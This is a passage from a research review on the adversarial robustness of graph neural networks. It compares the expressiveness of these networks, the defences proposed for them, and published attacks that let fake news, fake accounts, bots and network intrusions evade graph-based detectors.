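| PPGN, triangles | 0.006 | 2.98 | 0.06 | 0.009 |
| PPGN, four-cycles | 0.06 | 5.40 | 0.29 | 0.04 |
| PPGN, chordal cycles | 0.10 | 20.0 | 1.08 | 0.12 |
| I²-GNN, triangles | 0.003 | 3.25 | 0.20 | 0.03 |
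| I²-GNN, four-cycles | 0.04 | 2.16 | 0.19 | 0.03 |
| I²-GNN, chordal cycles | 0.02 | 6.75 | 1.56 | 0.30 |

Some of these errors are less striking as a proportion of the true count. A dense graph of this kind has about 61 triangles on average, so an error of 3 is roughly 5% of the total, while a sparse graph has only about three triangles. PPGN's error for chordal cycles is about a quarter of the true count. But an exact counting rule would make no errors at either density.

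The retraining experiment was meant to show which part of the networks causes the error. Both networks first turn a graph into a list of numbers, its representation, and their last layers calculate the count from it. If only the last layers were at fault, retraining them on dense graphs should fix the problem. Retraining removed most of the error, but the remaining error was about five to nine times as large as after full training on dense graphs. Campi and colleagues conclude that the representations do not reach their theoretical power to separate graphs. However, the representations of two graphs might still differ, but by too little for the last layers to use.

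In either case, expressiveness guarantees less than it may seem to. Campi and colleagues use the same definition of counting as Chen, Villar and colleagues, which requires only that, for any two graphs with different counts, some setting of the weights separates them. The setting may differ from pair to pair, the outputs need not equal the counts, and training need not find the setting. GPR-GNN's errors on Pubmed show the same gap between what a network can represent and what training finds. Campi and colleagues did not train their networks on attacked graphs, so better training might close part of the gap.

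### How firmly does a network separate two graphs?

A network can give two graphs different representations that are almost identical. Sverdlov (2026), in *Improving fine-grained expressivity of graph neural networks*, therefore asks how much of the distance between graphs a network preserves. The condition is

c · ρ(G, H) ≤ ‖F(G) − F(H)‖ ≤ C · ρ(G, H),

where F(G) is the representation of graph G, ρ is a distance between graphs, and c and C are positive constants. The distance is 0 exactly when the 1-WL test cannot separate the two graphs. One version looks for the best soft matching between their nodes, then adds up the mismatches in edges and features. The left inequality keeps distinguishable graphs apart, and the right one prevents a small change from having a disproportionate effect. The closer C/c is to 1, the more faithfully the network preserves distances.

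Summing over neighbours cannot satisfy the left inequality in general, even if the network first encodes the values well enough to distinguish every set of neighbours. Suppose one node has two neighbours with the value 2, and another has neighbours with the values 2 − δ and 2 + δ. The sums are equal, so the network also sums the squares, which gives 8 and 8 + 2δ². With δ = 0.01, each neighbour differs by 0.01, but the summed squares differ by only 0.0002. As δ shrinks, this difference shrinks much faster than δ does. Comparing the values in sorted order would preserve the difference of δ in each neighbour.

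Sverdlov's network, FSW-GNN, uses this idea. It projects the neighbours' features onto several directions, sorts the results along each one, and summarises the sorted values. If the network has as many layers as the graph has nodes, is wide enough, and takes features from a bounded range, almost every setting of its weights matches the 1-WL test and satisfies both inequalities. This guarantee is stronger than showing that one good setting exists, although the constants may still be poor. In tests where a label had to travel across a graph, FSW-GNN was 100% accurate at every distance up to 15 steps, but its accuracy fell beyond about 20.

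Sverdlov's tests of FSW-GNN concern long distances, not attacks, and the theory gives only partial protection. The constant C limits the effect of changes that are small according to ρ, but adding one edge to a node with few neighbours may not be a small change. A positive c also forces the representation to change whenever the 1-WL test can detect a change in the graph, even one that is irrelevant to the task. The distance ρ between two triangles and a six-node ring is 0, so these bounds do not help a network count triangles.

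### Weight constraints that limit sensitivity

Abbahaddou and colleagues limit sensitivity by constraining the weights of an ordinary GCN. In their network, GCORN, training keeps each weight matrix close to orthonormal, meaning that it rotates its inputs without stretching them. Before each pass through the network, GCORN repeatedly updates a weight matrix W by

W_new = W (I + ½(I − WᵀW)),

or a version with more terms. For a single weight of 0.8, the first two updates give 0.944 and 0.995, which approach 1.

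They designed the constraint mainly for attacks on node features, and Abbahaddou (2025), in *Key Principles of Graph Machine Learning*, still presents it as a defence against those. But they also prove a bound for structural attacks. If the averaging matrix changes by at most ε, the probability that the output moves by more than σ is at most

P ‖X‖ ε (1 + LP) / σ,

where L is the number of layers, ‖X‖ is the largest factor by which the feature matrix can stretch a vector, and P is the product of the same factors for the weight matrices. With two orthonormal layers, P is 1 and the expression is 3‖X‖ε/σ. If each layer can double the length of a vector, P is 4 and the expression is 36‖X‖ε/σ, 12 times as large.

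The bound is too loose to guarantee much on a large graph. A new edge between two nodes with four neighbours each changes the averaging matrix by at least 1/6, so with σ = 1 and two orthonormal layers the bound is at least ‖X‖/2. Pubmed has 19,717 nodes and 500 features. If each node's feature vector has length 1, ‖X‖ is at least 6.3 and the bound exceeds 3, but a probability can't change by more than 1. A smaller bound also doesn't necessarily mean fewer errors. Without bias terms, halving every weight in a GCN scales all class scores by the same factor, so the bound falls but every prediction stays the same, with or without an attack. If the constraint helps, it must change how the network weighs features against each other, not just shrink its output.

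The experiments are more encouraging. With 10% of edges changed, GCORN was more accurate than the GCN in 11 of 12 combinations of attack and dataset, by 2 to 11 percentage points, and it was the most accurate of seven methods in eight of the combinations. Under the meta-gradient attack on Citeseer, it reached 73.7%, compared with 63.2% for the GCN. The exception was DICE on Pubmed, where GCORN scored 78.1% and the GCN 79.4%. Neither of these attacks is designed to target GCORN, so the results do not show how accurate it would be under an adaptive attack.

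Abbahaddou and colleagues aim to make the GCN less sensitive while keeping its expressive power. A square orthonormal matrix loses no information because multiplying by it can be undone. But their GCORN can represent only what a GCN can, so its gains show that choosing different weights can make a network more robust without making it more expressive.

### Bit flips in the weights

*On the Relationship Between Robustness and Expressivity of Graph Neural Networks* (Kummer, Gansterer and Kriege, 2025) connects expressiveness to bit-flip attacks, which change the binary digits that store a model's weights rather than the graph's edges. In a common eight-bit format, flipping the first digit turns a weight of 5 into −123. The attacker must be able to alter the memory of the machine that runs the model, which someone who only controls accounts in a network cannot do.

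Kummer and colleagues studied how many flips in a network's weights it takes before the network can no longer distinguish graphs in a dataset. They found that networks that replace negative values with 0 are especially vulnerable on highly homophilous graphs whose nodes have few features or a single active one. This is plausibly because one flipped sign can make a feature's encoding negative. The network then replaces it with 0, so neighbours with that feature no longer contribute to the sum. Experiments on ten real datasets supported the main theoretical predictions. An expressive network can therefore lose its advantage through damage to its weights, but these results do not show whether it withstands changes to edges.

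## How well have structural attacks evaded graph-based detectors?

Most of the attacks described so far ran on citation networks, where the attacker could connect any two documents. People who run fake accounts can write any profile they like, but they need other users to accept their friend requests. *Graph-Based Fake Account Detection* (Safarpoor Dehkordi and Zehmakan, 2025) gives this as a reason to identify fake accounts by their connections. The argument is weaker for edges that need nobody's consent, such as those created when an account shares a post, a bot opens a web page or an infected computer contacts another machine.

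Researchers have attacked detectors that use both kinds of edge. For fake news, *Attacking Fake News Detectors via Manipulating News Social Engagement* (Wang, Dou and colleagues, 2023) used several kinds of controlled accounts to share chosen posts. *A General Black-box Adversarial Attack on Graph-based Fake News Detectors* (Zhu, Pan and colleagues, 2024) extended this approach to detectors that build different kinds of graph. *Robustness Evaluation of Graph-based News Detection Using Network Structural Information* (Zeng, Peng and Li, 2025) also used the community around each post.

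Among fake-account detectors, *Attacking Graph-based Classification via Manipulating the Graph Structure* (Wang and Gong, 2019) attacked those that spread reputation scores along edges, and *RoBCTRL* (Yang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) attacked those that look for bots. Zhao and colleagues tested their e-commerce detector on bots that change which pages they visit. In *Defending Network Intrusion Detection Systems Based on Graph Neural Networks*, Galli, Venturi and colleagues (2025) added network traffic to mislead an intrusion detector.

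| Study | Detectors | Graph | Assumed access | Budget | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | GCN, GAT, GraphSAGE | Accounts and the posts they share | Whole graph, labels and type of network, but not its weights | 170 or 1,600 accounts, up to five new shares each | 21–92% of fake posts misclassified |
| Zhu and colleagues | Eight, including GCN and Bi-GCN | Four kinds | Sharing records, but not how the detector builds its graph | One new post for each existing sharer | 23–100% of fake posts misclassified |
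| Zeng and colleagues | Five, including GCN and Bi-GCN | Accounts and the posts they share | Whole graph and the detector's predictions | 170 or 1,600 accounts | 21–90% of fake posts misclassified |
| Wang and Gong | Score propagation, then others including GCN | Four social networks | Full, then partial | 20 edge changes per target | 78–100% of targets missed |
| Yang and colleagues | Six, including GCN | Four social networks | Graph and some labels, but not the detector | 200 accounts; 0.35–15% more edges | GCN accuracy 2 to 29 points lower |
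| Zhao and colleagues | GraphSAGE | Shop sessions and pages | None, because the changes follow a simple rule | Two edges per bot session | AUC down from 0.971 to 0.958 |
| Galli and colleagues | E-GraphSAGE | Network endpoints and traffic | Only that a graph network is in use | Up to 20 added connections or 1,000 added nodes | One botnet's average detection rate only 2.7% |

All the studies except Wang and Gong's tested evasion attacks, which change the graph only after the detector is trained. The fake-news rates can include posts that the detector misclassified before the attack.

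### Fake news and controlled accounts

The three fake-news studies used the same two collections, Politifact and Gossipcop. Each contains news posts rated by a fact-checking site, with records of the Twitter users who shared them. In the version Wang and colleagues used, Politifact has 581 posts and about 1.07 million shares, and Gossipcop has 10,333 posts and about 3.08 million shares.

Wang and colleagues give the attacker three kinds of account. Bots have each shared only one post, so they are cheap but have little influence. Cyborgs, which people and software run together, have each shared more than ten. The study represents crowd workers, who are paid to take part, with accounts that have each shared more than 20 posts, all real news. On Politifact, the attacker controls 100 bots, 50 cyborgs and 20 crowd workers. Reinforcement learning decides which account shares which post, with a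 reward whenever a stand-in for the detector misclassifies a target.

In the main attack, accounts that have already shared the target post go on to share other posts, which adds no edges to the target. Suppose a detector scores fake posts +1 and real posts −1, then gives each account the plain average of the posts it has shared. An account that has shared only the fake target scores +1. After it shares three real posts, its score is (1 − 3)/4 = −0.5, so it now counts as evidence that the target is real. Wang and colleagues therefore recommend that platforms monitor an account's other activity as well as activity around the suspicious post.

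The GCN was the easiest detector to mislead, misclassifying 92% of fake posts on Politifact and 64% on Gossipcop, while GAT and GraphSAGE misclassified between 21% and 36%. The researchers attribute this to the GCN's weighted mean, which a few unusual neighbours can shift. Even newly created accounts with random connections made the GCN misclassify 48% of fake posts on Politifact. On real Politifact posts, these accounts had a higher success rate than the learned attack (38% against 31%).

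### Attacks that work on several kinds of graph

Wang and colleagues considered it impractical to attack detectors that classify a post's whole sharing tree, because the attacker would need many accounts. Zhu and colleagues attacked such detectors anyway, with a budget large enough to double the number of users who had shared the target post. Their method, GAFSI, adds fake sharing records to the data from which detectors build their graphs. The graph then includes the fake shares, whether it is a tree, a graph of accounts and posts, or a graph that links posts with many sharers in common.

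Bi-GCN, which runs separate GCNs up and down the tree, misclassified 21% of fake Politifact posts before the attack and 91% after it. On Gossipcop, the rate rose from 4% to 63%. The earlier attack SGA raised the rate to only 31% on Politifact and 8% on Gossipcop.

This comparison exaggerates the role of structure, because GAFSI also copies text from existing posts into the new ones, while Zhu and colleagues left them empty for SGA. A separate experiment shows how much the text matters. The table gives the percentage of target posts that each detector misclassified when it used post text as node features. UPFD-GCN is a GCN that classifies the sharing tree.

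| Content of the new posts | Bi-GCN, Politifact | Bi-GCN, Gossipcop | UPFD-GCN, Politifact | UPFD-GCN, Gossipcop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 12 | 4 | 10 | 3 |
| Empty | 14 | 12 | 13 | 4 |
| Copied from random posts | 20 | 12 | 19 | 17 |
| Copied from chosen posts | 91 | 71 | 95 | 70 |

New edges with empty posts did little harm. Against detectors that read the text, GAFSI therefore works mainly through the content of the posts, which the new edges carry into the classification.

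Structure mattered more when the detector represented each post using its author's earlier posts. On Politifact, UPFD-GCN misclassified 17% of posts before the attack, 37% when the attacker added replies at random places in the tree, and 79% when all the added posts shared the target directly. GAFSI, which uses a more elaborate method to place the posts, raised this only to 84%, so an attacker with enough suitable accounts would gain little from optimising their placement.

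### SI2AF and the community around a post

Zeng and colleagues' method, SI2AF, first divides accounts and posts into nested communities. It looks for the division that minimises structural entropy, the average number of bits needed to describe the next step of a random walk along the edges. If the walk rarely leaves a community, the community's label conveys most of that information.

For each target, the controlled accounts can share the target itself, real posts in its community or other fake posts there. Sharing the other fake posts gives the learning algorithm more feedback, because a single target may rarely change class in early attempts. SI2AF learns from the detector's predictions after each share and does not need the detector's weights. A platform would not normally reveal these predictions, and a real attacker could not test thousands of shares without leaving a public record.

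The table gives the percentage of target posts that each detector misclassified. GCAN is a fake-news detector that combines a graph network with attention to the text and the users who spread it.

| Detector | Politifact, fake | Politifact, real | Gossipcop, fake | Gossipcop, real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCN | 31 | 56 | 87 | 52 |
| GAT | 41 | 69 | 90 | 32 |
| GraphSAGE | 41 | 49 | 21 | 42 |
| Bi-GCN | 28 | 45 | 60 | 47 |
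| GCAN | 34 | 19 | 88 | 46 |

These rates need a baseline because the detectors were only 81% to 85% accurate on Politifact before any attack. Random new shares led to errors on 9% to 14% of fake Politifact posts, so SI2AF clearly does more than add noise there. Against GraphSAGE on fake Gossipcop posts, SI2AF's rate was 21%, compared with 15% for random shares and 20% for the best earlier attack.

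An attacker could also suppress real news by making a detector flag it as fake. The columns for real news cover this attack. On Politifact, it was easier than hiding fake news for every detector except GCAN.

Widely shared posts are harder to attack, as high-degree nodes were in the citation networks. When Wang and colleagues used ten crowd workers on Politifact, they misled the GCN on 30% of fake posts with fewer than ten shares but only 6% of those with more than 100. Against GraphSAGE, SI2AF's success rate fell from 44% for posts with fewer than ten shares to 35% for those with at least 100, a smaller drop than that of Wang and colleagues' method, which fell from 38% to 24%.

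### Does GraphSAGE resist better than a GCN?

GraphSAGE keeps a post's own features separate from those of its neighbours, so the text can still influence the classification whichever accounts share the post. On Gossipcop, GraphSAGE misclassified 21% of fake posts under attack, compared with 87% for the GCN, which seems to support this design strongly. The other results are less consistent. The table gives the percentage of fake posts misclassified under each study's own attack.

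| Study | Politifact, GCN | Politifact, GraphSAGE | Gossipcop, GCN | Gossipcop, GraphSAGE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | 92 | 28 | 64 | 36 |
| Zhu and colleagues | 100 | 85 | 57 | 92 |
| Zeng and colleagues | 31 | 41 | 87 | 21 |

GraphSAGE did worse than the GCN in two of the six comparisons. The reversal on Politifact in the last row may be chance, because that test had only 62 target posts and ten percentage points is at most six of them. The reversal on Gossipcop in the middle row is much larger. Zhu and colleagues let the budget grow with the number of shares, but a larger budget alone does not explain why GraphSAGE would be hurt more than the GCN.

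Results for the same attack also vary between studies. Zeng and colleagues found that GAFSI misled GraphSAGE on 20% of fake Gossipcop posts, compared with 92% in the original study. Wang and colleagues' method misled the GCN on 92% of fake Politifact posts in their own tests and 97% in Zhu and colleagues' tests, but only 21% in Zeng and colleagues' tests, although Zeng and colleagues used the published code and the same numbers of accounts. Detectors with the same name can evidently differ greatly after separate training runs. All three studies found that controlled accounts can mislead a GCN, but their results do not reliably rank detectors.

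### Reputation scores without a neural network

Wang and Gong attacked an older kind of detector, which companies have used to find malware and fraudulent users. Collective classification assigns a score to a few known accounts and spreads it along the edges. In the version they studied, known fraudulent accounts start at +θ, known honest ones at −θ and all others at 0. The final scores p satisfy

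p = q + wAp,

where q holds the starting scores, A is the adjacency matrix and w is a fixed weight for every edge. The detector flags an account unless its final score is negative. With w = 0.01, an unlabelled account with three neighbours at +0.5 has a score of 0.015 after one round. If it gains four neighbours at −0.5, the score becomes −0.005 and the account passes as honest. The method uses no layers or node features, but new neighbours can outvote old ones just as they can in a GCN.

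The researchers tested the attack on three social networks. In each, they created the fraudulent accounts by copying the network of honest accounts and joining the copy to the original with 10,000 random edges. They also used a Twitter network of 21 million users, where the fraudulent accounts were ones Twitter had suspended. The attacker had 100 target accounts and could change up to 20 edges at each.

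Before the attack, the detector found all the targets. Afterwards it missed 78% to 100% of them, depending on the network and on which targets the attacker chose, while random edge changes hid at most 6%. The attack was usually weakest on the Facebook network, where accounts have 44 neighbours on average. On Epinions, a network of reviewers, the attack worked almost as well when the attacker knew only 20% of the honest accounts.

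Wang and Gong repeated the experiment with unequal costs because some connections are harder for real operators to make than others. An edge between two fraudulent accounts cost 1, an edge to one of 100 compromised honest accounts cost 10, and an edge to any other honest account cost 100. When targets were chosen at random, the share of accounts the detector missed fell from 78% to 60% on Facebook but only from 85% to 82% on Twitter. The 1,891 edge changes on Facebook cost 19,342, so at most about 9% of them could have involved an honest account that the attacker had not compromised. The need for consent is therefore a weaker barrier if an attacker can take over a modest number of honest accounts.

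The next table compares this attack with Nettack, which targets GCNs, by the percentage of target accounts on Facebook that each detector missed. LINE learns a list of numbers for each node from the edges alone, which an ordinary classifier then uses.

| Detector | No attack | Wang and Gong's attack | Nettack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score propagation, fixed edge weights | 0 | 94 | 22 |
| Score propagation, learned edge weights | 0 | 93 | 13 |
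| Belief propagation | 1 | 92 | 28 |
| Random walks | 3 | 92 | 33 |
| LINE | 1 | 85 | 58 |
| GCN | 5 | 54 | 64 |

Each attack worked best against the type of detector it was designed for, but both also worked to some extent against other types. Wang and Gong's edges misled the GCN less than they misled any other detector tested, so the GCN's filter cannot be the general reason that such detectors fail. All of these detectors treat a connection to an honest account as evidence of honesty, and the attacker creates those connections.

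### Social bots

Yang and colleagues gave the attacker control of 200 accounts. They took 150 from the existing data and created the other 50 with a diffusion model, which adds noise to a real account's features and then removes it to produce a similar account. The attacker connected these accounts to the targets and used a GCN as a stand-in for the unknown detector.

The table shows accuracy in percent before and after the attack. SGC, from Wu and colleagues, is a GCN without nonlinearities between layers. The last row gives the accuracy of a detector that always chooses the larger class, calculated from the number of humans and bots in each dataset.

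| Detector | Cresci-15, 15% more edges | TwiBot-20, 4% more | MGTAB-Large, 4% more | MGTAB, 0.35% more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCN | 91.8 → 63.2 | 79.1 → 71.9 | 83.3 → 70.8 | 78.5 → 76.1 |
| GAT | 92.0 → 48.2 | 85.5 → 54.1 | 83.4 → 72.2 | 73.0 → 72.2 |
| GraphSAGE | 95.1 → 56.6 | 85.4 → 84.0 | 86.5 → 84.6 | 85.7 → 83.4 |
| APPNP | 94.6 → 49.3 | 76.2 → 65.1 | 84.0 → 72.2 | 83.7 → 77.1 |
| SGC | 92.0 → 53.3 | 78.4 → 69.1 | 81.8 → 72.0 | 75.8 → 74.1 |
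| Always the larger class | 63.2 | 55.7 | 73.1 | 73.1 |

Yang and colleagues attribute the small losses on MGTAB to its density. MGTAB has about 167 edges per account, compared with fewer than three in Cresci-15, so the new edges make up a tiny part of each neighbourhood. This is plausible, especially as the attacker added slightly more edges per account on MGTAB (about 0.6, against 0.4). But the losses also look small partly because the detectors had little or no advantage over a constant guess before the attack. GAT was no better than a constant guess. The GCN was about five points better and lost nearly half of that advantage, while APPNP lost about 60% of its own.

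Accuracy also doesn't distinguish bots that were missed from humans mislabelled as bots. On Cresci-15, the GCN's accuracy after the attack matches the share of bots in the data, which is the score it would get if it labelled every account a bot and missed none. The results show that the attack makes the detectors less accurate, but the number of bots that evaded them could be much higher or lower than the loss of accuracy suggests.

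GraphSAGE lost less than two points on the two large networks. Yang and colleagues attribute this to its random sampling of neighbours, which often leaves out the few added edges. Its separate treatment of an account's own features could also have helped, and the experiment does not distinguish between the two explanations. Even with both mechanisms, GraphSAGE lost almost 39 points on Cresci-15. APPNP, which gives a node's own prediction a fixed weight, had resisted Nettack well on Pubmed but fell to 49% on Cresci-15.

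Single-node injection adds one new account to mislead the classification of a chosen target. Zhu and colleagues point out that these methods usually choose the new node's features directly, and it may be impossible to create a real account or post with those features. They also mention an injection attack on bot detectors in which the new node's features are all zero, like an empty message, and say that such nodes have little effect. Their own results for empty posts agree with this.

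### Bots that change which pages they visit

A bot in an online shop can add an edge to the graph simply by opening another page. Zhao and colleagues simulated evasion by connecting bot sessions to popular pages and removing some of the sessions' visits to rare ones. Changing two edges per bot session lowered the AUC of their GraphSAGE detector only from 0.971 to 0.958.

The drop is small on this scale, but the probability of ranking a random human above a random bot rose from 2.9% to 4.2%, an increase of almost half. The study does not report the share of bots caught after the attack at a 1% false-alarm rate, which would matter more to a shop. The detector still outperformed the network that used only session features, though its lead shrank as the bots changed more edges.

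This is weak evidence of robustness, because the changes followed a fixed rule and did not respond to the detector. Two edges also alter a session with three page visits much more than one with 50. New pages reduced the detector's performance more than the simulated evasion did. The AUC was 0.963 for the second week as a whole, but 0.889 for sessions that week that visited only pages absent from the first. A bot that concentrates on newly listed products might therefore be harder to catch than one that visits popular pages as cover, even if its operator knows nothing about graphs.

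### Network intrusions

In the intrusion study by Galli and colleagues, each node is a network endpoint (an address and a port), and each edge is a record of traffic between two endpoints. The detector, E-GraphSAGE, decides whether each traffic record is malicious from its statistics and the surrounding graph. The attacker already controls a computer inside the network and can make it contact others, but sees neither the training data nor the detector's decisions. The researchers trained a separate detector for each threat in CTU-13, which contains botnet traffic, and TON-IoT, which contains attacks on connected devices.

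They simulated three kinds of attack, all with random choices of what to contact.

- *Harmless traffic.* Compromised computers open ordinary connections to random endpoints. This was the most damaging attack in nearly every test.
- *Malicious traffic.* Compromised computers send malicious traffic to random endpoints. Detection often fell at first and then rose again as the attacker added more, because many malicious connections form a pattern that the detector recognises more easily.
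- *New endpoints.* Previously unseen endpoints send harmless traffic. This had an effect only when the attacker added more than 100 of them.

The second result shows that a larger budget does not always help the attacker. More edges make evasion easier only if they resemble the edges of legitimate nodes.

The detector failed most severely on Menti, one of the botnets in CTU-13. It found every malicious record in the test set when traffic was unaltered, but when the attack added harmless traffic, its detection rate averaged 2.7% across five attack sizes, from one added connection to 20. This average must exclude the case without an attack, which alone would have raised it to at least 17%. Even one added connection must therefore have reduced detection to 14% or less.

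The way the graph represents traffic may contribute to this fragility. Each combination of address and port is a separate node, so a busy computer appears as many nodes with few edges each. The Menti training graph has 29,327 nodes and 49,720 edges, an average of 3.4 edges per node. One harmless connection can therefore make up a large part of a node's neighbourhood, as it did for the account with two neighbours in the toy example.

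### Retraining on altered graphs

Galli and colleagues also tried to prevent these failures with adversarial training, which adds altered examples to the training data. They trained each detector on normal traffic for 100 passes through the data, then for another 100 passes while adding a growing number of copies of harmless traffic records. They kept each record's statistics but replaced its two endpoints with rarely used ones, so the detector learned from graphs with harmless edges in unusual places.

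For Menti, the average detection rate under the attack with harmless traffic rose from 2.7% to 92.6%. Detection also improved substantially for several other threats, though no detector became perfect. Performance on unaltered traffic hardly changed, with the average F1 rising from 0.959 to 0.962 on CTU-13 and from 0.994 to 0.995 on TON-IoT. Average precision on CTU-13 fell slightly, from 0.980 to 0.974, so the detector did not become robust simply by flagging far more normal traffic.

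The training examples helped most against an attack that resembles them, since both add harmless traffic between previously unconnected endpoints. Galli and colleagues acknowledge that adversarial training generally works only against attacks similar to its examples and can create a false sense of security. But the same type of network as the Menti detector, with different weights, detected most of the hidden traffic, so the detector's failure did not come from a limit on what such a network can represent.

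Zeng and colleagues report that retraining their five fake-news detectors on a graph that included SI2AF's manipulations reduced the loss in predicted probability under attack by 41.5% on average. The table gives the average probability, in percent, that each retrained detector assigned to the correct answer for fake Gossipcop posts.

| Attack on the retrained detector | GCN | GAT | GraphSAGE | Bi-GCN | GCAN |
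|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.4 | 93.1 | 91.8 | 83.9 | 87.3 |
| SGA | 64.1 | 76.3 | 75.4 | 62.8 | 71.6 |
| GAFSI | 68.3 | 72.9 | 65.3 | 65.1 | 60.7 |
| Wang and colleagues' attack | 68.4 | 63.0 | 70.9 | 61.4 | 58.2 |
| SI2AF | 60.5 | 56.4 | 61.8 | 53.7 | 56.2 |

Retraining on SI2AF gave some protection against the three other attacks, so the detectors did not just memorise one set of fake shares. But with an average just above 50%, many fake posts could still have fallen below 50%. The study does not report how many did, nor does it show whether retraining made the detectors flag more real news as fake.

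### Evidence from real platforms

All of these attacks changed recorded data, so no platform could suspend the accounts and no real user could notice 50 strangers sharing an old post. Safarpoor Dehkordi and Zehmakan describe how people who run fake accounts on working platforms already adjust the accounts' connections to avoid detection. Some build dense clusters of fake accounts, others avoid connecting their fake accounts to each other so that each looks more authentic, and some connect to as many real users as possible.

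In the Twitter data that Wang and Gong used, about 18 million of the 265 million edges joined fraudulent accounts to normal ones, and each edge meant that the two users followed each other. The 145,183 known fraudulent accounts averaged about 124 of these edges each, far more than the 20 changes that Wang and Gong allowed. Many real users evidently accept connections from fraudulent accounts, which weakens the main argument for relying on connections to detect fraud. But these figures do not show that a graph-based detector missed a particular account because of its connections.

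Measuring how often fake accounts evade detection would require knowing which accounts are fake, and the usual labels are least reliable for the most successful fakes. Wang and Gong labelled accounts that Twitter had suspended as fraudulent and active accounts as honest. Safarpoor Dehkordi and Zehmakan criticise this kind of assumption because sophisticated fake accounts can stay active for a long time and real users close accounts for many reasons. A fake account that has evaded every check so far is therefore labelled honest in such data, and a detector trained on the data learns to treat it as honest.

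## How much of the reported weakness and protection survives fair testing?

The fake-news studies reported very different results for the same attack on detectors with the same name. Differences in training, targets and budgets can cause such disagreements. Ngo and colleagues tried to remove these differences by testing seven attacks and nine defences with the same procedure, in 453,461 experiments on six graphs.

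### One procedure for every network

Three of the six graphs are the homophilous citation networks Cora, Citeseer and Pubmed. Chameleon and Squirrel are heterophilous networks of linked Wikipedia pages, and the sixth graph is a citation network of 169,343 papers. On the first five graphs, the researchers randomly split the nodes five times into 10% for training, 10% for validation and 80% for testing. For each split, they tried many settings of every model, including 2,187 for the GCN, and kept the one with the best validation results on the unaltered graph. They then trained the chosen model three times, each time attacking 50 targets with one to five edge changes.

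Tuning changed misclassification rates by an average of 5.2 percentage points compared with fixed settings. On Cora and Citeseer, it often made networks more vulnerable. For instance, when the SGA attack poisoned the graph, the misclassification rate on targets was about 15 points higher for tuned GINs. On Pubmed, tuned GraphSAGE networks were more resistant. Tuning selects for validation accuracy, which does not measure robustness, so it can make a network more or less robust.

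The search could also replace the GCN's sum over neighbours with a mean or a maximum, so some of the "GCNs" in the benchmark may not strictly be GCNs. This makes the benchmark's results harder to compare with those of other studies.

### Which nodes the attacker targets

Most earlier studies chose target nodes as Zügner and colleagues did for Nettack: ten that the network classifies correctly with the most confidence, ten with the least, and twenty at random. Few nodes in a citation network have many neighbours, so such a sample contains few high-degree nodes. Ngo and colleagues chose targets that were correctly classified before the attack: ten with the highest degree, ten with the lowest, ten with the most confident predictions, ten with the least confident, and ten at random.

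Including degree in target selection lowered the misclassification rate by 9.8 points on average, with the largest effect on Pubmed. There, PR-BCD with two edge changes caused the GCN to misclassify 37% of the new targets, compared with 63% of those selected without using degree.

Earlier results therefore overstated how well attacks work on well-connected nodes. The new average is also unrepresentative, because a fifth of the targets are the ten best-connected nodes available. Rates for each degree are more informative, so the table gives the percentage of targets misclassified at each degree, averaged over four undefended networks and three strong evasion attacks.

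| Neighbours of the target | Cora | Citeseer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 88 | 84 |
| 2 | 84 | 83 |
| 4 | 65 | 60 |
| 8 | 50 | 26 |
| 14 | 6 | 0 |

Each attack in the benchmark changed at most five edges, yet the attacks changed the predicted class of half the Cora targets with eight neighbours. In the toy fraud detector, five edge changes could not do this to a node whose eight neighbours all had the same label, so real neighbourhoods are evidently more mixed.

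### Undefended networks

On Cora, the six established attacks flipped the GCN's predictions for 26% to 32% of targets with one edge change at test time. A naive baseline flipped 13%. The baseline uses no gradients, labels or stand-in model, and adds or removes an edge with equal probability. To add an edge, it randomly samples nodes and connects the target to the one with the most neighbours. When removing an edge, it samples the target's neighbours and disconnects the one whose surroundings have the largest total feature values.

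The next table gives the percentage of Cora targets that each network misclassified under evasion. PNA is a message-passing network that combines several ways of aggregating neighbours.

| Network | Naive, one edge | Nettack, one edge | Naive, five edges | Nettack, five edges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCN | 13 | 30 | 32 | 64 |
| GIN | 20 | 27 | 44 | 65 |
| GraphSAGE | 16 | 22 | 42 | 64 |
| PNA | 33 | 29 | 53 | 69 |

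GIN can separate more graphs than a GCN, but it was no harder to mislead with five changes and easier with the naive attack. PNA was the most vulnerable network in three of the four columns. With a single change, the naive attack beat every established attack on PNA in all three citation networks. The established attacks chose their edges using a GCN or a linear version of one, which is plausibly a poor guide to PNA because it aggregates so differently.

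Ngo and colleagues call GraphSAGE, which treats a node's own features separately, the most resilient of the four models. Much of its lead comes from Pubmed, where Nettack with four changes flipped 43% of GraphSAGE's targets and 59% of the GCN's. On the largest graph, SGA with five changes flipped 71% of GraphSAGE's targets and 59% of the GCN's. That test is a weak basis for a ranking because it used only one division of the nodes and only three of the seven attacks finished within the 120-hour limit. It does suggest that GraphSAGE's advantage depends on the graph.

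### How the main defences work

In every layer, GNNGuard compares the current representations of the two nodes each edge connects and gives the edge more weight the more similar they are. It gives no weight to edges with very low similarity. Each layer also keeps part of the previous layer's edge weights, because sudden changes could make training unstable.

In the toy detector, an account with two neighbours at +1 escaped the flag by connecting to three accounts at −1, which lowered its average to −0.17. If GNNGuard cuts the weight of each new edge to 0.2, the average becomes (2 − 0.6)/(1 + 2 + 0.6), or 0.39, and the account is flagged again. This protection works only if the new neighbours look different from the target. If the attacker finds accounts that score −1 but otherwise resemble the target, the new edges keep most of their weight.

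Pro-GNN learns a cleaned graph together with the network's weights. It looks for an adjacency matrix that helps classify the labelled nodes, stays close to the observed matrix, has few edges, connects nodes with similar features and has low rank. Low rank means a few broad patterns, such as communities, account for most of the connections. Scattered false edges between communities tend to raise the rank.

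In a simplified calculation that combines two of these aims, lowering an edge's weight from 1 to w adds a penalty of (1 − w)², and the remaining weight adds a penalty of w × d², where d is the distance between the features of the edge's two ends. The total penalty is lowest at w = 1 − d²/2. An edge between nodes with identical features keeps its full weight, an edge with d = 1 keeps half, and an edge with d² of 2 or more is removed. The full method has to learn a weight for every pair of nodes, which makes it hard to use on large graphs.

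Adversarial training leaves the graph alone and changes how the network learns. Each step first attacks the current network, then adjusts the weights θ to reduce the errors on the attacked graph:

minimise over θ the maximum over A′ of Loss(f_θ(A′, X)), with at most Δ changed edges.

The retrained intrusion detectors used a simpler version, in which a fixed procedure produced the altered examples. The full version needs a clean graph to start from, which a victim of poisoning does not have, so Ngo and colleagues left such defences out of the benchmark. In a citation network, the test nodes also already belong to the training graph, so a model could memorise how it classified them before the attack. It would then seem immune to edge changes without having learned anything that helps with a new node.

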